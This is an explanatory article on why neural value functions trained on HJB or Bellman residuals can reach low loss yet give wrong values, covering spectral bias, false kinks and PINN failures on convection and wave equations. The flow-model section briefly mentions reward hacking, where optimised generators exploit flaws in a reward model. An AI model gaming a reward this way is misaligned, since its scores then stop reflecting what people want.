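# Failure modes of neural value functions trained by residual consistency losses

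## Value functions and training on a residual

A value function assigns to each state of a system the best total outcome achievable from that state onward, such as the least fuel a spacecraft needs to reach its orbit or the highest score a player can expect from the rest of a game. Control engineers, economists and AI researchers use value functions because the right one lets them act well by looking only one step ahead. The Bellman equation, or its continuous-time counterpart, expresses exactly how the value at one state constrains the values at neighbouring states. Nobody can solve this equation exactly except in small or special problems, so a common substitute is to train a neural network to approximate the value function by making the *residual* small. The residual is the amount by which the network's output violates the equation at a given point.

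A value network trained on a residual can satisfy its equation almost perfectly and still give wrong values. *Low Residuals, Wrong Value* (Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual argument for trusting such a network, which is that if the equation has one solution and the residual is small on a dense set of points, the network should lie close to that solution. The paper shows that this argument fails for a class of equations that covers many control problems and games. The errors are also hard to notice, because the problems for which people most want a neural solver have no known answer to compare against.

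### States, policies and costs

At each time step an agent observes a *state*, takes an action, and receives a number, the *reward*, while the environment moves to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions: the *return* from time $t$ is the discounted sum of later rewards,

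$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k+1},\qquad 0\le\gamma<1,$$

and the value function of a policy is the expected return from a state under that policy. The *optimal* value function takes the best policy instead of a given one, and that is the meaning of "value function" from here on unless a particular policy is in view.

Control theory usually uses costs instead of the rewards used in reinforcement learning. A cost is a negative reward, so the choice affects only signs. The smallest total cost still to come is called the *cost-to-go* in control theory. In a corridor of ten cells with an exit at one end and a cost of 1 per step, a cell's cost-to-go is its distance from the exit, and the best policy is to move to the neighbour with the lower value.

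### From the Bellman equation to the HJB equation

With $c(x,a)$ for the cost of taking action $a$ in state $x$, and $x'$ for the next state, the Bellman equation is

$$V(x)=\min_a\big\{c(x,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big\}.$$

The corridor has no discounting or randomness, so the equation reduces to "a cell's value is one plus the value of its better neighbour". If a candidate function gives cell 7 the value 9 and cell 6, its better neighbour, the value 6, the residual at cell 7 is 2. Adding 5 to every value in the corridor leaves every residual unchanged, so only the condition that the exit has value 0 rules out the shifted function. This is why the equation always comes with a boundary or final condition.

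For a system that moves continuously, let the state follow $\dot x=f(x,u)$ under a control $u$, with running cost $c(x,u)$ and a final cost $g(x)$ at time $T$. The value function now depends on time as well:

$$V(x,t)=\inf_u\Big\{\int_t^T c(x(s),u(s))\,ds+g(x(T))\;\Big|\;x(t)=x\Big\}.$$

Kim and Yang (2019), in *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations for Q-Learning in Continuous Time*, go from the discrete idea to a differential equation in a few steps, which they carry out for a close relative of $V$ that also takes the current control as an argument. The first step splits off a short interval of length $h$, so that the value now equals the cost over that interval plus the value at its end, minimised over the control. A Taylor expansion of the later value gives

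$$V(x(t+h),t+h)\approx V(x,t)+h\,\big(\partial_tV+\nabla V\cdot f(x,u)\big).$$

The term $V(x,t)$ then appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing by $h$ and letting $h$ go to zero leaves the deterministic Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation:

$$\partial_tV+\min_u\big\{c(x,u)+\nabla V\cdot f(x,u)\big\}=0,\qquad V(x,T)=g(x).$$

The Taylor step needs $V$ to have derivatives. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) states the HJB equation as a theorem under that assumption. Kim and Yang adopt it at first, then drop it because value functions often have kinks, where the slope jumps. Kinks require a weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution.

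Noise changes the equation. Suppose random shocks also move the state, $dx=f\,dt+\sigma\,dB$, where $B$ is Brownian motion. Over a time $h$ the shocks have a typical size proportional to $\sqrt h$, so their square is of order $h$, the same order as the terms that survived above. The second-order term of the Taylor expansion therefore stays in. *A Temporal Difference Method for Stochastic Continuous Dynamics* (2025) does this expansion with Itô's lemma, the chain rule for such processes, starting from a discounted Bellman equation. In the undiscounted cost notation used here the result is

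$$\partial_tV+\min_u\Big\{c+\nabla V\cdot f+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\sigma\sigma^{\top}\nabla^2V\big)\Big\}=0.$$

The new term measures the value function's curvature and tends to smooth the function when the noise acts in every direction. The deterministic equation has no such term. It constrains only slopes, so a function whose slope jumps at some points can still satisfy the equation everywhere the slope is defined.

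### The residual as a training loss

Write $R[V](x,t)$ for the left-hand side of the HJB equation, evaluated on a candidate $V$. The true value function makes it zero wherever the derivatives exist. For a network $V_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, the generic residual consistency loss is

$$L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R[V_\theta](x_i,t_i)^2+\frac{\beta}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(V_\theta(x_j,T)-g(x_j)\big)^2,$$

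a mean squared residual plus a boundary term with weight $\beta$. No solution data enter apart from the boundary or final values.

The points $(x_i,t_i)$ in the first sum are the *collocation points*, the sampled states and times at which the loss evaluates the residual. The loss does not directly constrain $V_\theta$ between these points, so the method depends on having enough of them in the right places. The derivatives inside $R$ are computed by *automatic differentiation*. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin and Pearlmutter, 2015) describes this as a family of techniques, more general than backpropagation, for accurately evaluating derivatives of functions written as computer programs. It gives $\partial_tV_\theta$ and $\nabla V_\theta$ at any chosen point without a grid.

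A network trained this way is a *physics-informed neural network*, or PINN. *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis, 2017) introduced the name, though the idea of minimising a differential equation's residual over neural networks goes back to the 1990s. One of its tests was Burgers' equation, a model of fluid flow in which a steep front forms. From 100 initial and boundary values and 10,000 collocation points, a network with 3,021 parameters reproduced the solution with a relative error of 0.067%, measured against the known exact solution. With the same network and the same number of initial and boundary values, 4,000 collocation points gave an error of 27% and 2,000 gave 6.6%, so adding points did not reliably reduce the error. Raissi and colleagues acknowledged that nothing guarantees that training reaches the global minimum of the loss. They based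 their optimism on experience with well-posed equations that have a unique solution.

*Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models*, a review by De Ryck and Mishra (2024), describes the founding idea of PINNs as a "hope" that a network that nearly satisfies the equation and the boundary conditions is also near the solution. This requires four conditions. Some network of the chosen size must be able to reach a small residual, and the optimiser must find it. A small average residual over the collocation points must imply a small average over the whole domain. A small residual, in whatever norm the loss uses, must also force a small *value error*, meaning a small difference between the learned and the true value. This last condition is called *stability*, and it depends on the equation and the norm, so a better optimiser cannot provide it. De Ryck and Mishra identify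 training as the key bottleneck in practice, which may well be right for PINNs in general. But a failure of stability is harder to detect, because it can occur even when the loss is very low, whereas failed optimisation usually leaves the loss high.

### Three ways to learn values

Residual minimisation is one way to train a value network, but it is not the usual one outside the PINN literature. The alternatives are easiest to compare in reinforcement learning notation, where values are returns to be maximised.

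The most direct method is regression on observed returns, which means running the system, recording the total reward that followed each visited state, and fitting the network to those totals. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) trains a value function this way for generative models, using the squared difference between the predicted value and the reward that accumulated afterwards as the loss. Wrong values on states that the data cover raise this loss. However, the returns are noisy and require finished runs, and the learned values are those of the policy that produced the runs, which may not be the best one.

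Bootstrapping replaces the unobserved remainder of the return with the network's own estimate at the next state. The mismatch for one observed step is the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma V_\theta(s_{t+1})-V_\theta(s_t),$$

and the update is $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\delta_t\nabla_\theta V_\theta(s_t)$, with step size $\alpha$. The target $r_{t+1}+\gamma V_\theta(s_{t+1})$ depends on $\theta$ too, but the update treats it as a constant. For this reason it is only a "semi-gradient", and Elelimy and White note that convergence guarantees cover only linear approximators trained on states from the agent's own policy. Deep Q-networks (DQN) go further and compute the target from a delayed copy of the network, a *target network*, whose purpose, in the account of Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is to slow the moving target down. Most deep reinforcement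 learning algorithms use semi-gradient updates, including DQN and the widely used PPO and SAC.

Full residual minimisation treats the squared mismatch as an ordinary loss and differentiates all of it. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, write the loss as $\tfrac12\|TQ_\theta-Q_\theta\|^2$, where $Q_\theta$ gives the value of a state and action together and $T$ stands for the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. They trace the approach to work by Baird in the 1990s. For a single deterministic step, gradient descent gives

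$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\delta_t\big(\nabla_\theta V_\theta(s_t)-\gamma\nabla_\theta V_\theta(s_{t+1})\big).$$

Residual minimisation differs from bootstrapping only in its second gradient, which passes through the later state's value. When the values of two neighbouring states are inconsistent, bootstrapping adjusts the earlier state's value towards the estimate built on the later one. Residual minimisation adjusts both values until they are consistent, but they can be consistent and still be wrong.

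Lee and Yang attribute the method's relative neglect to its lower efficiency in practice and the difficulty of extending it to agents that lack a model of their environment. Part of that difficulty comes from random transitions. The Bellman error involves an average over possible next states, but an agent observes only one of them. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) therefore distinguishes the Bellman error from its sampled proxy, the temporal-difference error. Squaring the proxy adds the variance of the target to the loss, which shifts the minimiser. Lee and Yang cite more stable convergence with function approximation as an advantage of the method, since dynamic programming can lose its guarantees in that setting. However, stable convergence of the loss does not ensure accurate values, and *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) argues in its subtitle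 that the Bellman error is a poor replacement for the value error.

The question about low residuals and wrong values concerns full residual minimisation, with either a PINN or a Bellman loss. A failure found there does not necessarily carry over to a DQN or PPO agent, which is updated differently and can fail in other ways.

### Steering a generative model as a control problem

Value functions have a newer use in image generators. A *flow model* starts from random noise and moves it along a path to a finished sample. The path follows a velocity field $b_t$ learned by a neural network, so that $\dot x_t=b_t(x_t)$, where $x_0$ is pure noise and $x_1$ is the sample. The path is computed in small steps, and *How to Guide Your Flow* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this typically takes 50 to 100 network evaluations. *Diffusion models* are similar, but their paths usually include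 fresh noise, and their networks learn the *score*, the direction in which the probability density of partly noised data rises fastest.

The *base model* is the pretrained generator. A *reward model* is a function $r$ that scores finished samples, for instance by how much people would like an image. Alignment here means steering the path so that samples score higher while staying near what the base model would have produced. Staying near the base model matters because optimizing the reward too strongly can cause reward hacking, where samples score well because of flaws in the reward model, and mode collapse, where samples all come out alike.

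Huang and colleagues pose this as deterministic optimal control. The state is the partly generated sample, and the control $u_t$ is a change to the velocity:

$$\text{minimise}\quad J(u)=-r(x_1)+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\int_0^1\|u_t\|^2\,dt\quad\text{where}\quad \dot x_t=b_t(x_t)+u_t.$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes departures from the base model cheaper. The value function $V(x,t)$ is then the smallest cost still to come from a partly generated sample $x$. For very small $\lambda$ it is simply minus the reward of the sample that the base model would reach from $x$ if left alone. Inserting this problem into the HJB equation leaves a minimum over $u$ of $\|u\|^2/2\lambda+\nabla V\cdot u$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

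$$u^*=-\lambda\nabla V,\qquad \partial_tV+b_t\cdot\nabla V-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\nabla V\|^2=0,\qquad V(x,1)=-r(x).$$

The same rule appears in work on fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights instead of intervening during generation. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) trains the change in velocity to match the value gradient. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many fine-tuning methods for diffusion and flow models amount to regressing the score towards the base model's score plus $\nabla V/\alpha$, where $V$ is now a return and $\alpha$ weights closeness to the base model. The true gradient is intractable in high dimensions, so every practical method estimates it. *Diamond Maps* (2026) explains that, in the usual probabilistic version of the problem, this is because the value of a half-finished sample depends on all the ways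 it could be completed. A network that has learned $V$ would avoid this difficulty, provided its gradient is correct.

Adding a constant to $V$ doesn't change the steering rule, because the rule uses only the slope of $V$, which shows which small displacements of the sample would help and by how much. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) makes the same point for control in general, where the value gradient measures how sensitive the optimal future reward is to a displacement of the current state. Small errors in level can accompany large errors in slope. For example, adding a ripple of $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to the true value function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by as much as 10. Neural networks are prone to the opposite error, missing a fine ripple that the true function has, because they tend to learn smooth trends before fine detail (spectral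 bias).

The residual of the guidance equation also depends only on the derivatives of $V$, not on $V$ itself. The loss fixes the value of $V$ only at $t=1$, where the finished samples are. The network can learn correct values at earlier times only by carrying the reward backwards through its derivatives, and the term $\|\nabla V\|^2$ is the same whether a slope points towards high reward or away from it.

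## Slow learning of fine detail in value functions

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to fit the low-frequency waves that make up a function's broad shape before the high-frequency waves that add fine detail. As a result, a network usually learns less fine detail in the available training time than it could represent. A value function missing this detail can have nearly correct values but badly wrong slopes.

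### Why the broad shape comes first

The explanation starts with ordinary regression, where gradient descent reduces the squared error between a network $f_\theta$ and known target values $f^*$. Near its current parameters the network is approximately linear, so a small parameter change $\delta\theta$ changes the output at $x$ by

$$f_{\theta+\delta\theta}(x)-f_\theta(x)\approx\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\delta\theta.$$

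Suppose the error at a training point $x'$ is $e(x')=f_\theta(x')-f^*(x')$. A gradient step on that point, with step size $\eta$, is $\delta\theta=-\eta\,e(x')\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')$. Substituting it gives the change at every other point:

$$f_{\theta+\delta\theta}(x)-f_\theta(x)\approx-\eta\,K(x,x')\,e(x'),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x').$$

$K$ is the *neural tangent kernel*, or NTK. It measures how far a correction at one point also moves the output at another. In very wide networks $K$ hardly changes during training. With $K$ fixed, the error splits into independent parts, one for each eigenfunction of $K$, meaning a pattern that the kernel only rescales, by a factor $\lambda_i$ (its eigenvalue). After $t$ steps the part of the error along pattern $i$ is

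$$e_i(t)\approx e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,e_i(0).$$

*On the eigenvector bias of Fourier feature networks* (2020) reports that in conventional fully connected networks, the eigenvalues shrink steadily as the frequency of the pattern rises. *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (Yang, Ajay and Agrawal, 2022) cites a bound for networks with ReLU units and inputs on a sphere: the eigenvalue at frequency $k$ falls no faster than $k^{-(d+1)}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. The number of training steps then grows as a power of the frequency, with an exponent that rises with the dimension, although the paper's abstract says the growth is exponential.

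The target $\sin x+0.1\sin 10x$ illustrates the effect. Let the eigenvalues for its two frequencies be 1 and 0.01, as a $k^{-2}$ rule gives, let $\eta=0.01$, and start from a network that outputs zero. After 500 steps, the broad wave's error has fallen to $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, of its initial value, but the fine wave's error is still at $e^{-0.05}$, or 95%. The mean squared error has dropped by 99%, from 0.505 to 0.0045, so training looks almost finished. Yet the slope is still off by as much as 0.95, when the target's steepest slope is 2. Reducing the fine wave's error to 0.7% takes 50,000 steps.

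Spectral bias comes from the kernel, not from frequency itself. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay, 2026) gives a counterexample in which a model sums fixed sine waves with trainable amplitudes. If the waves are orthogonal on the training points, the model learns every frequency at the same rate.

### Residuals that contain derivatives

Because a residual loss compares derivatives, it weights errors differently at each frequency. If the learned value function is off by $a\sin kx$ and the equation contains a first derivative, the residual is $ak\cos kx$. An error of 0.01 at frequency 100 then adds as much to the loss as an error of 1 at frequency 1. With a second derivative, the residual is of size $ak^2$. Broad errors, which shift the value of a whole region, therefore add the least to the loss for their size. In the deterministic HJB equation,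 the factor $k$ applies only to variation along the system's trajectories, so an error that varies only across trajectories leaves almost no residual, however fine it is.

The discrete Bellman equation has the same weakness. A constant error $c$ in the value function produces a Bellman error of only $(1-\gamma)c$, or $0.01c$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

The network's bias slows the learning of fine detail, while the loss's weighting speeds it up. If waves are eigenfunctions of the kernel and boundaries have no effect, the value error at frequency $k$ decays at the rate $\eta\lambda_k k^2$ for a first-derivative residual and $\eta\lambda_k k^4$ for a second-derivative one. With the eigenvalues of the two-wave example, a first-derivative residual cancels the bias exactly, while a second-derivative residual makes the error in the fine wave decay a hundred times faster than the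 error in the broad one. Real kernels fit these assumptions less neatly, so experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

*When and why PINNs fail to train* (2020) derived the kernel of a PINN, found that its eigenvalues also decay rapidly, with most of them near zero, and concluded that PINNs suffer from spectral bias. But rapid decay implies only that some error patterns persist. These may not be the fine ones, because a PINN's kernel also contains the differential operator, as *Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights* (2025) points out. *Investigations on convergence behaviour of Physics Informed Neural Networks across spectral ranges* (2023) studied how the bias varies with the order of the equation.

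He, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Frequency Bias to Spectral Balance*, found that the answer depends on the network. In their earlier work with two-layer networks the bias towards low frequencies won despite the derivatives. With deeper networks it could reverse. They took a rapidly oscillating solution of the Poisson equation, a second-order equation, and trained four-layer networks for 2,000 iterations, either by fitting the known solution directly or by minimising the residual. The relative errors were:

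| Activation function | Fitted to the solution | Trained on the residual |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cubed ReLU | 0.60 | 0.185 |
| Sine, with scaled first-layer weights | 0.069 | 1.83 |

The cubed-ReLU network has a strong bias towards low frequencies, which the derivatives roughly cancelled, so it did better on the residual than on the solution itself. The sine network has almost no such bias, so the derivatives dominated. The broad part of the solution hardly improved, and the relative error was above 1, which is the error of an output of zero everywhere. He and colleagues often saw the residual loss keep falling while the value error stagnated or grew. The Poisson equation is stable, so a small enough residual would force the value error down, but the loss can fall a long way before that happens.

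### Fine detail in reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues asked whether spectral bias hinders off-policy reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from stored transitions that may have come from a different policy than its current one. Values here are returns to be maximised.

Yang and colleagues' toy problem has a single state variable $s$ between 0 and 1, a reward equal to $s$, and two actions. Each action determines the next state using its own randomly drawn piecewise-linear map with ten turning points. The value function is more complex than these maps because the reward $t$ steps ahead depends on applying them $t$ times, which multiplies their slopes. Applying a map with slope 3 five times gives a slope of 243, while a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks a reward five steps away by only 5%. When Yang and colleagues lengthened the horizon, or raised the discount factor from 0.1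 to 0.99, the value function's spectrum shifted towards high frequencies.

A four-layer network with 400 units per layer missed much of the value function's fine detail after 400 epochs of fitted Q iteration, which repeatedly regresses the network onto Bellman targets computed from its own estimates. The same network also missed the detail when fitted directly to the true values, so bootstrapping wasn't the cause. Nor was the network too small, since a 12-layer version did no better. The original network fitted well after 2,000 epochs, so it had needed more training steps.

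Their remedy changes only the first layer, which becomes $\sin(Wx+c)$, with trainable weights whose initial spread depends on a bandwidth setting. The outputs, called *Fourier features*, give the later layers waves of many frequencies as inputs. This raises the kernel's eigenvalues at high frequencies, so a correction at one state changes the values of other states less. With this layer and no target network, 400 epochs were enough for a perfect fit. With a target network, a large constant offset remained, which is the kind of broad error that the Bellman equation penalises least.

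They then tried the layer on eight simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind control suite. The main algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), in which a *critic* network estimates values and an *actor* network chooses actions. The Fourier version learned faster on the complex tasks and matched the standard one on the simpler ones. On Quadruped-run, a task with a four-legged robot, it matched the standard network with a sixth of the updates, which cut the running time by 32%. The gain came from the critic, because Fourier features in the critic alone worked as well as in both networks, while in the actor alone they made no difference. The critic's value error was also lower, mostly early in training.

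Without a target network, the standard network failed on all eight tasks. The main text reports only minor losses for the Fourier network on seven of the eight, but the appendix describes weaker results, with full performance on two tasks, reduced performance on three and no learning on the other three.

All these agents, including those that Yang and colleagues trained with a second algorithm, DDPG, learned by bootstrapping rather than pure residual minimisation. Each update is therefore ordinary regression, where spectral bias applies in its original form. The study is good evidence that networks learn some of the detail in value functions slowly, but it does not test training that differentiates both sides of the equation.

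Later work confirmed the speed-up but also found a drawback. Li and Pathak had published a similar design in 2021 with the opposite explanation, that Fourier features learn smooth functions and so ignore noise in the bootstrapped targets. *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs and reproduced the faster learning. Both designs ended up at similar high frequencies from a wide range of starting frequencies, which supports Yang and colleagues' account of what the critics learn.

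But the Fourier agents were more sensitive to noise. On Quadruped-run, the Fourier agent outscored the standard agent when the noise added to the observations at test time was low. With moderate noise, it scored about 250 after 900,000 steps, while the standard agent scored about 400. Both had the same actor architecture, and only the actor chooses actions at test time, so the Fourier agent's actor was presumably more sensitive because of the critic that trained it. Penalizing large weights reduced the sensitivity, but standard networks with the same penalty did as well or better in every noisy environment.

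Mavor-Parker and colleagues also fitted networks directly to the true value function of Mountain Car, a small control task, leaving out some regions of the state space. Networks with high-frequency Fourier features fit the training regions closely but failed on the held-out ones, where a ReLU network did well. Networks trained with a residual loss could fail similarly between collocation points. Researchers still use Fourier features. *Fourier Features Let Agents Learn High Precision Policies with Imitation Learning* (2026) finds that they increase sensitivity to fine detail, though in policies rather than value functions.

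### Error measured frequency by frequency

Researchers have recently measured spectral bias in some networks but not in others. In *Iterative Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Fourier-Enhanced Features*, Wu, Aguiar and colleagues (2025) trained a PINN on a convection equation, which moves a pattern along without changing its shape. The initial pattern combined ten sine waves of equal amplitude, and the network reproduced the high-frequency ones poorly. This looks like a classic case of spectral bias, although researchers dispute whether spectral bias explains the failures of PINNs on convection equations in general.

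Other evidence comes from *operator networks*, which learn the map from an equation's input, such as its initial condition, to its solution. The two studies here trained them by regression on solved examples, which involves no derivative weighting. *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (Heinlein and Taraz, 2026) splits the error into modes, ranked by how much of the training solutions each mode accounts for. On two wave and flow equations, the networks learned the dominant, low-frequency modes best, but most of the error still came from the large and intermediate modes because the smallest ones account for so little of the solutions.

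Ainslie and colleagues challenge the usual reading of such results as spectral bias. They trained five operator models on the Poisson equation and measured the error at each frequency. In dense networks, the absolute error was about the same at all but the lowest frequencies, and it fell at all of them together. The true solution's components shrink as frequency rises, so beyond some frequency they are smaller than the error. With smooth inputs, the relative error then grows as $k^4$, where $k$ is the frequency, so it is 10,000 times larger at ten times the frequency. A plot of relative error would therefore suggest spectral bias even though the network did not learn the higher frequencies later.

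Some of the kernel's patterns were learned slowly, but in the dense networks each of these was spread over many frequencies. In a linear Fourier neural operator, whose patterns are single waves, high frequencies were learned last when the inputs were smooth. The training data also mattered. When the inputs excited all frequencies equally, a dense network without nonlinearities learned the whole map to machine precision. Ainslie and colleagues also cite Khodakarami and colleagues (2026), who found that the bias depended on the optimiser as well as the architecture.

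Which explanation is right may not matter much for a value function, because an error with the same amplitude at every frequency $k$ still produces a slope error proportional to $k$.

Error plots alone are rarely enough to identify the cause of a poor fit. In *Gen-PINNs*, Akmal, Sepehrnoori and Pyrcz (2026) trained a standard PINN on Burgers' equation for only 500 epochs and got a relative error of 35%. They name spectral bias as one cause, along with poorly balanced loss terms and a slow optimiser. Yet the network roughly captured the steep front and missed the smooth stretches on either side, which spectral bias alone would not produce, though the largest single error was right beside the front.

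### Preconditioning and iterated Fourier features

If derivatives in the residual cause the imbalance, integration can undo it. The *Green's function* of a linear differential operator defines the integral that inverts the operator. He and colleagues apply such an integral to the residual before squaring it, so that the loss approximately measures the value error. This is a form of *preconditioning*. They use the Green's function of the Laplace operator even when the equation is more complicated. On a one-dimensional equation with rapidly oscillating coefficients, this cut the relative error from 0.96 to 0.018, while fitting the solution directly gave 0.0019. On a two-dimensional version, the error fell from 1.39 to 0.10. The method added little training time, taking 259 seconds instead of 256 in one two-dimensional test.

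The test equations are all linear, second-order and elliptic, a class that describes steady states such as the temperature of a plate in equilibrium. A deterministic HJB equation is first-order and nonlinear and has no ready-made Green's function, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to it.

Wu and colleagues instead add high frequencies near the network's output. They briefly train an ordinary PINN, then pass its last hidden layer through random sine and cosine functions and take a weighted sum of the results as the solution. For a linear equation the loss is quadratic in these weights, so they can solve for the best weights exactly. They alternate this solve with single gradient steps on the hidden layers. On a fast convection equation, the average relative error fell from 0.90 to 0.0027. On a high-frequency Helmholtz equation, which describes steady vibrations, the ordinary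 PINN did not converge, while their method reached an error of 0.016. The same two-stage training without the sine and cosine functions failed to converge on both equations.

The method is sensitive to the spread of the random frequencies. On the Helmholtz equation, a spread of 0.2 gave an error of 0.105 and a spread of 20 gave 0.0046, so a user needs a rough idea of how fine the solution's detail is to choose the spread. For nonlinear equations, which usually include HJB equations, the exact solve is no longer available, and training can stall in a local minimum. On Burgers' equation, the two-stage scheme only halved the error of ordinary joint training, from 0.0049 to 0.0024.

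### Why a kink needs high frequencies

The kinks in deterministic value functions typically lie where two different plans cost the same. The simplest kink is $|x|$ at zero, and between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ its decomposition into waves is

$$|x|=\frac{\pi}{2}-\frac{4}{\pi}\Big(\cos x+\frac{\cos 3x}{9}+\frac{\cos 5x}{25}+\cdots\Big).$$

The waves' heights fall as $1/k^2$, but their slopes fall only as $1/k$. With frequencies up to 9, the sum is within 0.064 of $|x|$ everywhere, about 2% of its range. Its slope, however, climbs gradually from $-1$ to $1$ across a strip about 0.4 wide, instead of jumping at zero. In the middle of the strip the slope is zero, so a controller following it would get no direction. Adding higher frequencies narrows the strip, but no finite number of smooth waves produces a true jump.

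The function $|x|$ satisfies the equation $|V'|=1$ everywhere except at zero, but the rounded version violates it throughout the strip. The mean squared residual is roughly proportional to the strip's width, so when a network can form sharp corners, each one adds very little to the loss, even if the true value function has no corner there. In a pursuit game on a torus, Fourier features led networks to folded solutions with such false corners.

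## Wrong solutions of the convection and wave equations

False corners are not the only way for a network to combine a low loss with wrong values. The convection equation has exactly one solution, which is smooth everywhere, and standard PINNs can still get it almost entirely wrong. The usual test is

$$\partial_t u+\beta\,\partial_x u=0,\qquad u(x,0)=\sin x,\qquad u(0,t)=u(2\pi,t),$$

for $x$ between 0 and $2\pi$ and $t$ between 0 and 1. The initial pattern moves along at speed $\beta$, so the solution is $\sin(x-\beta t)$. At $\beta=50$ the wave travels around the domain about eight times.

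Convection is also one of the simplest value function problems. When $\lambda=0$, the guidance equation for flow models becomes $\partial_tV+b_t\cdot\nabla V=0$, a convection equation with varying velocity and with values known at the final time instead of the initial time.

At high $\beta$ a standard PINN reproduces the sine wave at $t=0$, but its output soon fades to nearly zero and stays there. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues made this a standard test in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (2021). They trained a network with four layers of 50 units using L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients, and tried a wide range of learning rates. Averaged over at least ten random seeds, the relative error was 75% at $\beta=20$, 90% at $\beta=30$ and 96% at $\beta=40$.

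The network was large enough to represent the solution. When Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained it at a low $\beta$ and then raised $\beta$ in stages, the error at $\beta=30$ fell from 90% to 2%.

The wave equation, $\partial_{tt}u=4\,\partial_{xx}u$, is a common companion test. A string with fixed ends starts at rest in the shape $\sin\pi x+\tfrac12\sin\beta\pi x$, usually with $\beta=3$, and the solution is

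$$u(x,t)=\sin(\pi x)\cos(2\pi t)+\tfrac12\sin(\beta\pi x)\cos(2\beta\pi t).$$

Standard PINNs typically end up with an error of around 30% here, so the failure is less complete.

### A zero loss with wrong values

Let $e$ be the network's error and $R$ its residual. Along a line that moves with the wave, the error changes at exactly the rate $R$, so

$$e(x_0+\beta t,\,t)=e(x_0,0)+\int_0^t R(x_0+\beta s,\,s)\,ds.$$

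If the initial and boundary conditions hold exactly, squaring this and averaging over the domain shows that the mean squared error is at most half the mean squared residual. The speed $\beta$ does not appear in the bound, so the equation is stable. A function that fits the initial sine wave but is zero almost everywhere else must therefore have a mean squared residual of at least about 1.

The training loss can miss this. Suppose the collocation points form a grid with rows 0.01 apart in time, and consider

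$$u(x,t)=\varphi(t)\sin(x-\beta t),$$

where $\varphi$ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 between the first two rows and is flat at both. The residual is $\varphi'(t)\sin(x-\beta t)$, which is zero on every row. The initial and boundary conditions hold too, so the loss is exactly zero, yet the function is zero for 99% of the time interval. Its mean squared residual over the whole domain is at least 50, all of it in one thin strip.

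*Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (He and Yuan, 2026) restates a general theorem from the paper that introduced the PINNMamba network. For any finite set of collocation points, infinitely many functions have zero residual at those points and a nonzero residual almost everywhere else. The theorem does not show that training finds these functions.

Points not used in training reveal the strip if enough of them fall inside it. A sample of 100 uniformly random points misses it 37% of the time, while a sample of 10,000 has about 100 points in it.

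### A hard loss landscape

Krishnapriyan and colleagues attributed the failure to optimisation. They plotted the loss while moving the trained network's parameters along the two directions of greatest curvature. The loss surface was smooth at $\beta=1$ but became irregular at larger values, where the optimiser appeared to be stuck in a local minimum with a high loss. If so, the failure is visible in the training loss.

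Rathore, Lei and colleagues (2024) found in *Challenges in Training PINNs* that the loss is *ill-conditioned*, meaning that it curves sharply in some directions and is almost flat in others. Steps small enough for the sharply curved directions make hardly any progress along the flat ones. The largest curvatures exceeded $10^4$ for the convection equation and $10^5$ for the wave equation, while many others were close to zero. Most of the ill-conditioning came from the residual term, which contains the derivatives.

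L-BFGS rescales the directions in parameter space, which reduced the largest curvatures at least a thousandfold. With the best settings, running the standard gradient method Adam and then L-BFGS reduced the convection error at $\beta=40$ to 0.4%, so a good optimiser can minimise the loss even though it is difficult to do.

On a harder wave equation with $\beta=5$, the same combination reached an error of 5.5%, compared with 35% for Adam alone. L-BFGS then stopped before the gradient reached zero because it could not find an acceptable step size. A Newton-type method started from that point reduced the error to 1.3% and the loss from 0.0011 to 0.00006.

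In most of these runs, the training loss indicated the error fairly well. On the convection equation, a loss of $10^{-3}$ corresponded to an error of about 10%, and a loss of $10^{-5}$ to about 1%, which is the square-root relation that the stability bound suggests. But a few runs had a loss near zero and an error near 100%. Rathore and colleagues plotted two such failures and found that the networks fitted the initial condition and were almost constant elsewhere. A constant satisfies the convection equation exactly, but the jump from the sine wave to the constant violates it, so checking the residual at fresh points would probably have revealed these failures.

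### Values that do not spread from the initial condition

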